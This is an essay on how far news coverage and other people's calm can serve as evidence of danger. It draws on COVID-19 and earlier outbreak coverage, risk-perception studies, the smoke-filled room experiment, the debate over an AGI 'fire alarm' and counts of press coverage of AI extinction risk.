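Peacock and colleagues found that network coverage of the virus jumped on 21 January, as the impeachment trial was getting under way, and again on 25 February. They found no comparable jump when the trial ended on 5 February. Berezow, in *Truth*, says instead that the American media paid closer attention to the virus only after the trial ended.

The three big evening newscasts covered the virus heavily during the impeachment trial, though they gave impeachment more time. Legal Insurrection's *Study Found CNN Barely Paid Attention to Wuhan Coronavirus* (2020) reports that the virus took up 14 percent of their coverage between 17 January and 5 February and was the lead story in 19 of 57 broadcasts. At two and a half minutes per broadcast, that is about 140 minutes. PJ Media's *What Iowa Caucuses?* (2020) reports that the same newscasts spent 236 minutes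 on impeachment in January and 88 on the Democratic presidential race.

CNN viewers saw much less about the virus, which got 12 minutes a day, or 1.6 percent of the network's coverage, over roughly the same period. On 26 January, an interviewer on Boise State Public Radio (2020) complained that live impeachment hearings had pushed out other news, including the virus.

These airtime figures come from the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog that wanted to embarrass CNN. But GDELT Project's *Business And International Television News Covers Coronavirus More Than CNN/MSNBC/FOX* also shows that CNN gave the virus far less time than BBC News or Bloomberg, and that Fox News and MSNBC neglected it too. Coverage on the three American cable channels rose sharply on 5 February, as we would expect if the trial had been limiting it. The quarantine of a cruise ship off Japan that week may also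 have contributed.

So the impeachment story is partly true of cable news and mostly false of the evening newscasts. It is less clear whether there was a lull in February. Worldwide coverage drifted down for about three weeks, but Peacock and colleagues found no lull at the American networks. By 27 February the virus was the lead story on every network evening newscast and on the websites of three leading newspapers, according to Jones in *A guide to responsible coronavirus reporting*. In another count, reported by Fox News, the Media Research Center found 634 minutes of coverage on the weekday evening newscasts between 17 January and 13 March. That is about five minutes per broadcast, or more than a quarter of its news.

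"Barrage" therefore describes the coverage more accurately than "silence". Anyone who followed the news knew by late January that something serious was happening in China.

### Heavy coverage with a reassuring message

Much of this coverage presented the danger as being elsewhere. *How did UK media get the threat of Covid so wrong?* (Georgalakis, 2020) examined 238 articles about the virus that the BBC published online in February, about eight a day. Of these, 199 mentioned China and 39 mentioned the *Diamond Princess*, the cruise ship quarantined off Japan. The word "ventilator" appeared once. The articles repeatedly said that the National Health Service could cope and compared the virus to seasonal flu.

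A word count is a crude test, since an article can discuss crowded hospitals without mentioning ventilators. But newspaper stories about British health workers show a similar gap. *Carrying Out Rapid Qualitative Research During a Pandemic* found that none of the seven such stories in February mentioned the supply of protective equipment, compared with 17 of the 43 in March.

Some writers thought the coverage was already too frightening. On 31 January, BMJ's *Is reporting of the coronavirus producing viral panic?* (2020) criticised headlines about a "killer virus". On 12 February, Thompson's *Coronavirus in America* (2020) told readers to keep their panic in check, pointing out that only 13 people in the United States had fallen ill. A week later, the journalism website Nieman Lab published Wahl-Jorgensen's *Feeling panicked about coronavirus?* (2020), with a subtitle warning that coverage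 of new epidemics "often stokes unnecessary fear".

In the version of the article in The Conversation, Wahl-Jorgensen reports that almost 100 newspapers had published 9,387 stories about the outbreak in about a month, and that 1,066 of them mentioned fear. The same papers had published only 488 stories about seasonal flu that didn't mention the coronavirus, although flu kills 290,000 to 650,000 people a year and the new virus had by then killed about 1,400.

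The counts don't support the charge of unusual scaremongering very well. About 11 percent of the coronavirus stories mentioned fear, compared with 8 percent of the flu stories. Comparing deaths is also misleading, because infections with a new virus can grow exponentially. If 100 people in a country have a virus and the number of infections doubles every five days, it takes 20 doublings, or 100 days, to reach 100 million. By mid-February 2020 the newspapers had published hundreds of times as many stories per death about the coronavirus as about flu, and within a year the coronavirus had killed more than two million people.

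A reader could have made a better comparison with flu on 12 February. Suppose she thought the virus would probably kill very few Americans, but had a 10 percent chance of infecting 40 percent of them and killing one in 200 of those infected. That outbreak would kill about 660,000 people, so the expected toll was 66,000, slightly more than the 61,000 deaths that experts were then citing for a bad flu year.

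The low case numbers were also less reassuring than they looked. Stover notes that many Americans heard of few or no confirmed cases nearby and concluded that they were safe. This argument from silence was weak because it assumed that nearby cases would be detected. The first American test kits were faulty and few people could get a test, so an area with a growing outbreak might well have reported no cases.

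### Were journalists repeating the experts?

In early 2020, many US health experts thought the coronavirus was less of a threat to Americans than flu. KFF Health News' *Many US Health Experts Underestimated the Coronavirus … Until It Was Too Late* collects examples. On 24 January William Schaffner, an infectious disease expert at Vanderbilt University, called the risk to Americans "trivial" compared with flu. On 18 February JAMA, one of the world's leading medical journals, released a podcast titled "The 2020 Influenza Epidemic — More Serious Than Coronavirus in the US". As late as 2 March the vaccine developer Paul Offit said he couldn't imagine the virus doing a tenth of the damage that flu does every year.

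A reader who distrusted newspapers and went to the medical journals could therefore have ended up even calmer. But the experts on this outbreak openly disagreed, unlike the ozone experts of 1982. In a blog post on 7 January, Daniel Lucey of Georgetown University called the outbreak "Disease X", the WHO's name for an unknown germ that could cause a devastating epidemic. He also emailed a special warning to journalists, doctors and officials, and "just got silence". Amesh Adalja of Johns Hopkins began blogging about the virus on 20 January and thought it was impossible to contain.

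Anthony Fauci, then the top American infectious disease official, defends the experts who expected a repeat of SARS, which infected about 8,000 people and disappeared. Few people yet knew that the new virus could spread from people without symptoms. That is a good defence of the January forecasts, but a much weaker one of the March forecasts.

The experts also had reasons to sound calm that had little to do with this virus. Several told KFF Health News that scientists worry about seeming alarmist or crying wolf. Reassurance is weak evidence of safety if experts would probably offer it whether or not an outbreak was dangerous. Suppose a reader expected them to be reassuring 95 percent of the time when an outbreak was going to fade and 80 percent when it wasn't. If the reader had put the probability of disaster at 10 percent, the experts' reassurance should have lowered it only to about 8.6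 percent.

Government actions were more informative. On 23 January China closed off Wuhan, despite the enormous disruption this would cause. If a reader thought a government was five times as likely to do this when it could not easily contain a virus as when it could, the news should have raised her probability that the virus was hard to contain from 10 to about 36 percent. Reading the same news in other papers should not have raised it further.

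### Why silence in Wuhan meant little

People in Wuhan had the most to gain from an early warning, but their newspapers gave them hardly any. China Media Project reviewed the official papers for January and found that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's national newspaper, did not mention the outbreak in its first twenty issues of the year. In the same period, fourteen of *Hubei Daily*'s twenty front pages were identical to those of the *People's Daily*. The local media did not mention the outbreak while Wuhan's annual political meetings were in session.

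*Chutian Metropolis Daily*, a more commercial paper, carried a few short reports. On 1 January it reported that there were no clear signs of human-to-human transmission, and the next day that police had taken in eight people for spreading inaccurate information about the pneumonia. In the week before the lockdown, it reported that tens of thousands of people had gathered for a banquet and that the authorities were giving away 200,000 tickets to tourist sights.

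*What Caused the Outbreak of COVID-19 in China* attributes the shortage of Chinese reports to deliberate media controls, which left most people unprepared. *Health Communication Through News Media* offers a more innocent explanation, that journalists need time to investigate and check a story. That may account for a few days' delay, but it doesn't explain why local coverage stopped during political meetings, or why reports in China multiplied around 20 January, when the government admitted that the virus was spreading between people.

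Fu and Zhu collected 1.2 million posts about the outbreak from the social network Weibo between December and February, and found that censors had blocked only 2,104 of them. Censors may have had little to delete because people who had read about eight arrests decided not to post. *Limited Early Warnings and Public Attention to Coronavirus Disease 2019 in China* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2020) found that Weibo users paid the outbreak little attention before 20 January.

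Suppose a Wuhan resident heard a rumour from a nurse and thought there was a 30 percent chance that a dangerous epidemic had begun. If she had only a 5 percent chance of reading about a real epidemic in the local papers, finding no report there should have lowered her estimate only to 29 percent. Doctors in her city had detected the danger, as Soviet officials had at Kyshtym, but they weren't free to publicise it. The authorities reprimanded the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang for spreading rumours after he warned of a SARS-like virus in December 2019.

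Americans and Britons were in a better position, because newspapers outside China were reporting on the outbreak by the second week of January. Those papers still relied partly on Chinese officials for case counts and for information about how the virus spread.

### Loud coverage of smaller outbreaks

The early coverage of COVID-19 was heavy, but several less deadly outbreaks have been just as hard for Americans to miss.

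| Outbreak | Attention in the United States | American deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | The president urged everyone to get vaccinated | 1 from the virus, about 30 from a nerve disease after vaccination |
| Swine flu, 2009 | 31% of news space in one week | About 12,500 |
| Ebola, 2014 | More cable airtime than the coronavirus had in its first weeks | 2 |
| COVID-19, 2020 | 14% of evening news coverage during the impeachment trial | About 350,000 in 2020 |

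In March 1976 President Ford announced his vaccination programme with Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the inventors of the two polio vaccines, at his side. That autumn three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after being vaccinated at the same clinic. The deaths made national news and several states suspended vaccinations, although some elderly people die on any given day, vaccinated or not. The vaccine's real danger was Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that affected roughly one extra person for every 100,000 vaccinated and led to the end of the programme. The epidemic never came, and the programme did more harm than the virus.

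The 2009 swine flu outbreak was a real pandemic, but news coverage peaked months before the disease did. Pew Research Center's *PEJ News Coverage Index* (2009) found that swine flu filled 31 percent of the American news space it studied in the week from 27 April. By the following week its share had fallen to 9 percent, according to RBR. *Pandemic Public Health Paradox* (Reintjes, Das and colleagues, 2016) found the same early peak in Britain, Germany, Spain, Denmark and the Czech Republic. In Britain coverage was heaviest around the end of April, six weeks before the first British death and about six months before deaths peaked. *Major Infection Events Over 5 Years* found that the media paid little attention to flu at its autumn peak.

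The April coverage may still have been reasonable. A new virus was spreading quickly, and early reports from Mexico suggested that it killed a worrying share of the people it infected. Once scientists learned that most cases were mild, editors had good reason to run fewer stories. But in October, when vaccination had just begun, a British reader would have been badly wrong to conclude from the drop in coverage since April that the virus had gone.

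COVID-19 coverage also peaked early. Worldwide coverage fell steadily after 18 March 2020, although daily new cases in the United States kept rising until 24 April.

Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016. American hospitals treated eleven patients, two of whom died. GDELT Project's *How Does Coronavirus Coverage Volume Stack Up Against Ebola And Zika?* shows that Ebola had received more American cable airtime in 2014 than the coronavirus had by the time of publication. The coronavirus had overtaken it by 31 March, according to GDELT Project's *Covid-19 Beats Ebola, Vaping and The Opioid Epidemic On Television News* (2020). An American who saw constant coverage of Ebola in October 2014 could rightly conclude that the disease was terrible, but not that she was likely to catch it.

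A later Ebola epidemic, which began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, killed more than 2,000 people but was much easier for Americans to miss. Wahl-Jorgensen cites a Time comparison showing that, in the first month of each outbreak, English-language print media published 23 times as many articles about the coronavirus as about this Ebola epidemic.

Americans who remembered these outbreaks had some excuse for complacency in 2020. Lawrence Gostin, a health law scholar at Georgetown, told KFF Health News that there had been "a lot of fire alarms with no fire". Readers could not have inferred from the volume of early coverage that this outbreak was different, because swine flu had received at least as much in 2009.

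### What does quiet coverage of bird flu mean?

H5N1 bird flu has been a possible pandemic for more than two decades. In 2005 David Nabarro, who coordinated the United Nations' response, said that a flu pandemic might kill between 5 million and 150 million people, and the estimate made headlines around the world. By the end of 2025 the WHO had recorded just under 1,000 human infections since 2003. Nearly half of those patients died, although the true death rate is probably lower because mild cases often go undetected.

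Bird flu turned up in American dairy cattle in March 2024. By the end of 2025 the virus had infected about 70 people in the United States, mostly farm workers with mild illness, and killed one. It had not begun spreading steadily from person to person. The CDC ended its emergency response in July 2025 and folded its bird flu updates into its routine flu reports, which gave journalists fewer occasions to write about the virus.

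If newspapers report little about bird flu, a reader can be fairly sure that a large human epidemic isn't already under way in her country, because hospitals would fill up and reporters would notice. Suppose she thought there was a 5 percent chance that such an epidemic had started two months ago, and a 95 percent chance that she would have heard about it if it had. Hearing nothing should lower her estimate to about 0.3 percent. But she can learn almost nothing from this silence about whether the virus will acquire the ability to spread between people in the next ten years. Reporters can't cover a mutation before it happens, and there is little to report now because it hasn't happened.

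### Seeing the smoke

On 27 February 2020 the blogger Jacob Falkovich, who was not an epidemiologist, published an essay titled "Seeing the Smoke". The title refers to an experiment in which people stayed in a smoky room if the others seemed calm. Falkovich thought that many people had read enough to worry about the coronavirus but were waiting for someone else to act first. He urged them to trust their own reading of the evidence and make sensible preparations, even if they felt silly.

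The evidence was much stronger by then than in January. Known cases in Italy had risen from three to about 650 in a week. Two days before the essay appeared, Nancy Messonnier of the CDC had warned Americans to expect the virus to spread in their communities and perhaps to disrupt their lives severely. Peacock and colleagues link the jump in coverage on 25 February to a Senate debate about emergency funding, but Messonnier's warning came on the same day and probably contributed. Falkovich's essay was therefore consistent with the news, whose content he took more seriously than most readers did.

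People remember the essay because it turned out to be right. Hardly anyone rereads the blog posts that told Americans to stock up for Ebola in 2014, so we can't tell from this one success how often amateurs who warn of a pandemic are right. Berezow makes a similar point about people who claimed to have known all along, and argues that "betting against Chicken Little is usually safe".

That is a fair description of the record, but it doesn't show that preparing was foolish. KFF Health News lists seven earlier scares that left the United States largely unscathed: SARS, swine flu, MERS, Ebola, Zika and two strains of bird flu. A simple way to estimate the chance that the next scare will be a disaster is to add one imaginary disaster and one imaginary false alarm to the record, which gives one in nine, or about 11 percent. At those odds, spending $100 on preparations is worthwhile if they would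 save more than about $900 worth of trouble in a real epidemic. Two weeks of food is easily worth buying, since people can eat it anyway. Closing a country's schools at the first report of a new virus would be much harder to justify, because most such closures would prove unnecessary.

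## Do people judge risks by the news and by each other's calm?

Falkovich thought that people look at each other before deciding whether to worry. Psychologists have long made the better-known claim that people look to the news and that it misleads them. Both claims matter to a reader who wants to use coverage as evidence, because she may count it twice if it has already shaped her sense of a danger, and a third time if it has also shaped her neighbours' reactions.

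### The standard story

In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. It often works because common things are usually easier to remember, but it misleads people when something else makes the examples memorable, such as a week of front-page coverage.

Five years later Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked Americans to estimate how many people died each year from 41 causes. As Pachur recounts, they concluded that people overestimated sensational causes, such as botulism, tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated "quiet killers", such as diabetes, stroke and asthma. They also went through a local newspaper for a year, and Combs and Slovic extended this work with their own newspaper counts. Nineteen of the causes never came up,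 including diabetes and breast cancer. Homicide killed 23 percent fewer people than suicide but came up 9.6 times as often. People's estimates seemed to be skewed in the same way as the newspaper's coverage, presumably because the coverage made dramatic deaths easier to recall.

This became one of the most repeated findings about risk, and Kahneman later wrote that media coverage warps people's estimates. But Lichtenstein and colleagues did not statistically test whether people's errors differed between dramatic and undramatic causes of death. They fitted a line to the estimates and noted which causes lay above and below it.

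### Pachur's test

Pachur ran the missing test and looked for studies that had repeated the original. He screened 816 articles and asked other researchers for unpublished data, but found only two later datasets that covered at least half of the 41 causes and measured both people's estimates and media coverage. He had helped to collect both datasets. The Swiss one comes from *How do people judge risks*, so that paper's finding that the media hardly matter does not independently support his.

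He classed 22 causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, based on the original researchers' descriptions, and left out two they hadn't described as either. As a check, he had 250 Americans rate how dramatic each cause was. He then ranked the causes by deaths, by coverage and by people's estimates. For example, if homicide killed more people than 20 of the other causes but got more coverage than 30 of them, it would rank ten places higher by coverage than by deaths.

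The table shows whether dramatic causes moved up more than undramatic ones. The odds are Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios that compare two statistical models, one in which drama makes a difference and one in which it doesn't.

| Dataset | Participants | Drama distorts coverage | Drama distorts people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 74 | 750 to 1 for | 8 to 1 for |
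| Germany, 2005 | 45 | 2 to 1 for | 5 to 1 against |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 85 | 16,000 to 1 for | 5 to 1 against |
| All three | 204 | 2,400 to 1 for | 7 to 1 against |

The German evidence on coverage looks weak with the two categories, but it rises to 62 to 1 when the ratings are used instead. Across the three datasets, the media ranked dramatic causes about ten places too high relative to undramatic ones, while people ranked them only about one place too high.

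People's estimates did follow how many deaths from each cause they could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances. The evidence favored this link over no link by 120 to 1, whereas for news coverage it favored no link by about 6 to 1. Relying on these deaths was also sensible, because they matched the official statistics at least as well as coverage did in all three countries.

Coverage did carry some information about deaths in these data, though. On a scale where 1 would be a perfect match, the ranking by coverage matched the ranking by deaths at 0.74 in the United States and Germany and 0.48 in Switzerland. Other studies found almost no correlation, but they mostly compared causes that kill a lot of people, whereas this list runs from smallpox and fireworks to heart disease. The amount of coverage may help a reader tell a very rare cause of death from a very common one, even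 if she can't use it to tell which of two common ones kills more.

The evidence that people resist distorted coverage is weaker than the evidence that coverage is distorted. The samples were small, and comparing ranks can't detect an error that leaves the order unchanged. If everyone believed there were twice as many murders as there are, homicide might keep the same rank. When Pachur added eight datasets that had measured people's estimates but not coverage, the odds against a distortion fell to about 2.5 to 1, which he calls inconclusive. An analysis using the drama ratings suggested a small distortion. His university's press release, TUM's *People don’t overestimate the frequency of dramatic causes of death* (2024), goes too far in saying that the extra studies confirmed his conclusion. It is safer to conclude that any distortion in people's estimates is much smaller than the distortion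 in the news.

### Can attention alone make a risk seem worse?

Pachur's participants estimated numbers of deaths, and he accepts that the media may still affect how risky something feels. Experiments suggest that paying attention to a risk can alone affect how risky it feels.

Mrkva, Cole and Van Boven (2021), in *Attention increases environmental risk perception*, showed people pairs of pictures of environmental risks. Just before each pair appeared, a rectangle flashed on one side of the screen. People tended to choose the risk nearer the rectangle as more severe and more frightening. The same thing happened when an unrelated letter-search task drew their eyes to one side. The researchers kept viewing times equal. A flashing rectangle is just as likely to appear beside a slight risk as a grave one, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1, but it still changed people's judgments.

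Krava, Carmeli and Bereby-Meyer, in *The hidden threat*, found a similar effect for the risks of doing nothing, such as skipping a medical screening. People rated these risks as more severe when the experiment directed more attention to them. We can't tell from either set of experiments how much a month of headlines would change someone's opinion of a danger.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Lauriola, Di Cicco and Savadori (*Apocalypse now or later?*, 2024) counted headlines about the war in 22 Italian news outlets during three 15-day periods, and surveyed a panel of 397 Italians at the end of each. Headlines fell from 921 in March to 355 in May and 127 in July. Panel members' estimates of the chance of a nuclear world war fell steadily over the same months. Their worry about it fell sharply at first and then more slowly, much as frightening words in the headlines became less common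 after March and then levelled off.

This is weak evidence that the headlines caused the fear. Official nuclear threats also faded between March and July, which gave editors a reason to print fewer stories and readers a reason to worry less. With only three surveys, anything else that declined that spring would also have matched the drop in fear. The headlines were also about the war in general, and most of them may not have mentioned nuclear weapons.

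### Familiar deaths and new dangers

These findings don't necessarily conflict. Someone can know that sharks kill very few people and still be afraid to swim.

People also have more evidence of their own when they judge familiar causes of death. At American death rates, someone who keeps in touch with 300 people for ten years can expect about six of them to die of heart disease and will probably not lose any to murder. This sample is small, but news editors didn't select it. By contrast, nobody knows a victim of a nuclear world war, and a new chemical that causes cancer after twenty years will have no known victims in its first year. When people can't recall such deaths among those they know, they may rely more on the news. This would explain why Mazur found that fear of new technologies rises with coverage, while Pachur found almost no effect of coverage for familiar causes of death. Lauriola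 and colleagues cite an earlier study of genetically modified food in which people's sense of the risk rose and then fell with the amount of news.

One weakness of this explanation is that Pachur's list includes botulism, lightning and fireworks, and hardly anyone knows a person who died from those. If people relied on the news whenever they had no personal experience, they should have overestimated these causes. Perhaps they reasoned that a cause of death must be rare if it had never killed anyone they knew. That reasoning works for lightning, which kills a few people every year, but not for a latent risk, which may kill nobody for decades and then many people at once.

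A reader judging a new technology should suspect that news coverage has already influenced her first impression of the danger. If months of stories have raised her estimate from 5 to 15 percent, she can't use the same stories to raise it again to 30 percent.

### The smoke-filled room

People also judge danger by how others react. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latane and Darley (1968) asked students to fill in a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. The researchers also tested eight groups of three students with no actors, and in five of these groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

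If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have reported it in about 98 percent of groups. But someone did in only three of the eight groups.

The students who stayed put said afterwards they hadn't thought there was a fire. They had taken the smoke for steam, vapour from the air conditioning or, in two cases, a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. A reader may likewise not realise how much other people's calm has reassured her.

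Psychologists call one explanation pluralistic ignorance. Each person is unsure, tries to look calm while watching the others, and takes their calm as a sign that they know the situation is safe.

An example shows how much this weakens calm as evidence. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that the smoke comes from a fire, and two other people are sitting still. Assume that people always ignore harmless vapour. If each of the two had a 75 percent chance of reacting to a fire, whatever the other did, there was a 1 in 16 chance that both would sit through one, and their calm should lower your estimate to about 6 percent. If they are like the students in groups, there was at least a 5 in 8 chance that both would sit through a fire, and your estimate should stay at 38 percent or more.

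Grace (2021), a researcher on the future of AI, doubts that the experiment proves groups are too calm. Nobody was in danger, so perhaps the groups were right and the students who were alone were too jumpy. The podcast Skeptoid describes a later study of videos of public conflicts, in which at least one bystander stepped in about 90 percent of the time, and more often when more people were present. But a fight is much harder to explain away than a little smoke. A bigger crowd also makes it more likely that someone will help, even if each person is less likely to. Other people's calm is probably least informative when the signs of danger are ambiguous, as they are for most latent risks.

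### When public calm and press silence depend on each other

Seeing few news stories about a hazard and having friends who aren't worried about it may not give a reader two separate reasons to feel safe. Her friends may be calm because they have seen few stories, and editors may be running few stories because their readers don't seem interested.

Suppose a layperson thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a technology is dangerous, and press silence is half as likely if it is dangerous as if it is safe (a likelihood ratio of 0.5). If her friends' calm were independent evidence with the same ratio, the silence and the calm together would lower her estimate to 2.7 percent. If her friends are calm only because the press is silent, their calm adds no evidence, and her estimate should fall only to 5.3 percent.

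If editors also cover what readers worry about, and readers worry about what editors cover, either high or low levels of coverage and worry can last for years without any change in the danger. The level of coverage then depends largely on what started it. Radon had been in people's houses all along, but it stayed out of the headlines until Stanley Watras set off the alarms at his plant.

In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the law professor Cass Sunstein described how worry can spread through what they called an availability cascade. When somebody voices a fear, the danger comes to mind more easily and so seems more plausible, which leads more people to voice it. Some of them know little about the danger and assume that the people already worried know more. Others have private doubts but go along because disagreeing would make them look ignorant or callous. Activists and companies who understand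 this can start a cascade deliberately.

Kuran and Sunstein give the example of Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 a television programme reported that it caused cancer, and frightened parents stopped buying apples. Regulators classed it as a probable human carcinogen, but Kuran and Sunstein argue that the alarm went far beyond the evidence. If a shopper heard about Alar from the television, her sister and her child's school, all three reports probably came from the same source.

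Under pressure to go along, people may also respond to a burst of coverage, like that of AI risk in September 2026, by voicing worries they already had or don't really have. Their concern is then poor evidence that they have learned something new. A reader will learn more from someone who had another way of finding out, such as the Swedish plant workers whose instruments detected fallout from Chernobyl before any newspaper reported the accident.

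### Will there be a fire alarm for AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) applies the smoke experiment to AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Yudkowsky has long warned that AGI could destroy humanity, and he was answering people who proposed to wait until it was clearly close before working on its dangers.

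He points out that smoke under a door is a better sign of fire than an alarm is, since most alarms go off when nothing is burning. But people who sit and watch smoke will leave when an alarm rings, because everyone has heard it and nobody will look foolish for going. He argues that AI will have no such alarm. Any sign that AGI is near will be open to dispute, so there will never be a moment when everyone knows it is acceptable to be alarmed.

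Yudkowsky's main reason is that a breakthrough can look distant even to the people about to make it. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one. These cases are hand-picked, and Yudkowsky grants that many people who said "fifty years" were right. But if experts would say "fifty years" whether a breakthrough was two years away or fifty, we learn little when they say it.

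Yudkowsky also describes a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered examples. He concluded that their confidence about the distant future did not come from any worked-out model of progress.

Milestones are ambiguous too. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but they also learned that chess was easier for a machine than they had thought. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that people had proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that AGI was imminent, and that AI has since managed them all, yet most people did not draw that conclusion. So far, this evidence supports Yudkowsky.

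In her reply, *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace agrees that embarrassment makes people too slow to react, but doubts that they need an alarm or are waiting for one. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people with calm companions stayed in the room even while a fire alarm was ringing. She thinks alarms get people out of buildings mostly by waking them up, making an unbearable noise or giving someone in authority a reason to order them out.

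In her view, concern about a danger usually builds gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another goes to look, and each person who speaks up makes it less embarrassing for the next. She argues that concern about ozone, the climate and genetic engineering all grew without a single event that convinced everyone. Her examples have the opposite bias to Yudkowsky's, because they include only dangers that people did come to worry about and leave out any that everyone went on ignoring.

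Grace also notes that once a worry becomes the mark of a political side, members of that side may instead be embarrassed not to share it, which is the pressure that Kuran and Sunstein describe. She suggests that a famous scientist calling AI dangerous is more like a fire alarm than a computer's win at Go is, because someone respected has taken responsibility for the judgment. But such a statement mainly changes what people are willing to say, and it is evidence of danger only to the extent that the scientist had good grounds for making it.

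They disagree about how society comes to act, but on either account a reader shouldn't feel safe merely because no event has yet made everyone take AI risk seriously. If such an event is unlikely whether or not the danger is real, its absence has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so someone who put the danger at 5 percent on other grounds should stay near 5 percent. The lack of an alarm isn't a reason to panic either. Grace advises people to keep reading the signs they have, while allowing for the chance that embarrassment is making everyone look calmer than they are.

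## How much has the press covered AI risk, and why did the amount change?

Before September 2026, the press wrote about AI constantly but rarely mentioned that it might kill everyone. That month, a little-known researcher's resignation post set off a burst of coverage of this danger. The size of the increase depends on which stories one counts, because stories about AI have always greatly outnumbered stories about the harm it does, and only a small fraction of the stories about harm mention extinction.

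### AI, its harms and extinction

In the 2010s most stories about AI were about companies and their products. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 Reuters Institute study of British news, in which nearly 60 percent of the articles centred on an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A later review of 30 studies found that coverage had grown strongly and was largely positive. These studies don't support the complaint, made by many computer scientists at the time, that the press was obsessed with killer robots. A reader in 2018 who noticed more and more stories about AI was mostly seeing product launches, which companies would have announced whether or not AI was dangerous.

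*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the most useful count of later coverage. The researchers collected English-language articles about AI that national news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify the negative effects reported in each article and sort them into categories.

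| Articles | Number | Share of the AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| About AI | 42,853 | 100% |
| Reporting a negative effect of AI | 16,312 | 38% |
| Reporting an existential risk | About 1,180 | 2.8% |

"Existential risk" here covers human extinction, loss of control over AI systems and AI that works against human interests. The outlets in the sample together published about 35 such stories a month. Among the articles that reported a negative effect, 50.6 percent mentioned harm to society, such as lost jobs or political deception, and 32.9 percent mentioned legal problems, such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories at 7.24 percent, ahead of environmental damage. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 versus 6.8 percent).

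These figures are rough. In a test on 1,060 summaries, GPT-4o put about 15 percent into a plainly wrong category, and such errors matter most for a rare subject. If it had mislabeled only 2 percent of the other articles as being about existential risk, those would make up about 300 of the 1,180 in that category. It will also have missed some articles that belonged there. The researchers dropped six further categories that the model couldn't identify reliably, so existential risk might have ranked lower than fifth in a full list. They also couldn't read most articles behind paywalls.

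*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a second study by the same team, sorts 12,385 articles from six countries about AI's negative effects into seven risk categories from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database. Extinction falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which also includes chatbots with flimsy safeguards. This category appeared in 20 percent of the American articles, but that figure overstates how many discussed extinction. Left-leaning American outlets mostly wrote about unreliable products in this category, while right-leaning ones wrote more about catastrophe. The two studies also use the same news database and cover the same period, so they are not independent evidence about how much the press covered AI risk.

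### The 2023 statement and the years after it

The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), but warnings about AI became major news only in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That year, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google so that he could speak freely.

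In May 2023, hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the three leading AI companies also signed it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. El Economista's *The Fiction Caught up with Us* remarks that this looked like very strange marketing at the time, since the companies were warning that their product could kill its buyers.

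Journalists were already describing the technology in extreme terms. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites a Columbia University study from the same month, which found that early coverage of ChatGPT and similar systems had swung between utopian and dystopian extremes. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, researchers who examined newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023 found that papers in all three countries commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

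Interest in extinction then seems to have faded. In March 2026 a Canadian podcast asked *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* It answered that people had moved on and started using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. This is an impression rather than a count, and the 27-country study can't confirm it, because its published figures combine all 34 months. But it fits what Downs wrote about public attention. Nothing suggests that the danger had passed, and AI systems became far more capable in those years.

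### Paid warnings

By April 2026 advocacy groups were paying to have AI risk discussed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how ControlAI, a British non-profit, sponsored videos by YouTube creators. One reached 1.6 million views, and another, an episode of the science programme SciShow, reached 1.8 million. The videos on ControlAI's own channel had received about 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026.

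The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley trained experienced creators and required 60 percent of what they made during it to be about AI's effects on society. Some of these videos were about jobs or surprising behaviour by current systems rather than extinction. Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump also funded the other side, through political groups that attacked the "doomers".

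If a viewer sees three charity-sponsored videos about AI in a week, the number of videos reflects the charity's budget and is hardly evidence of danger. She might still learn from their content.

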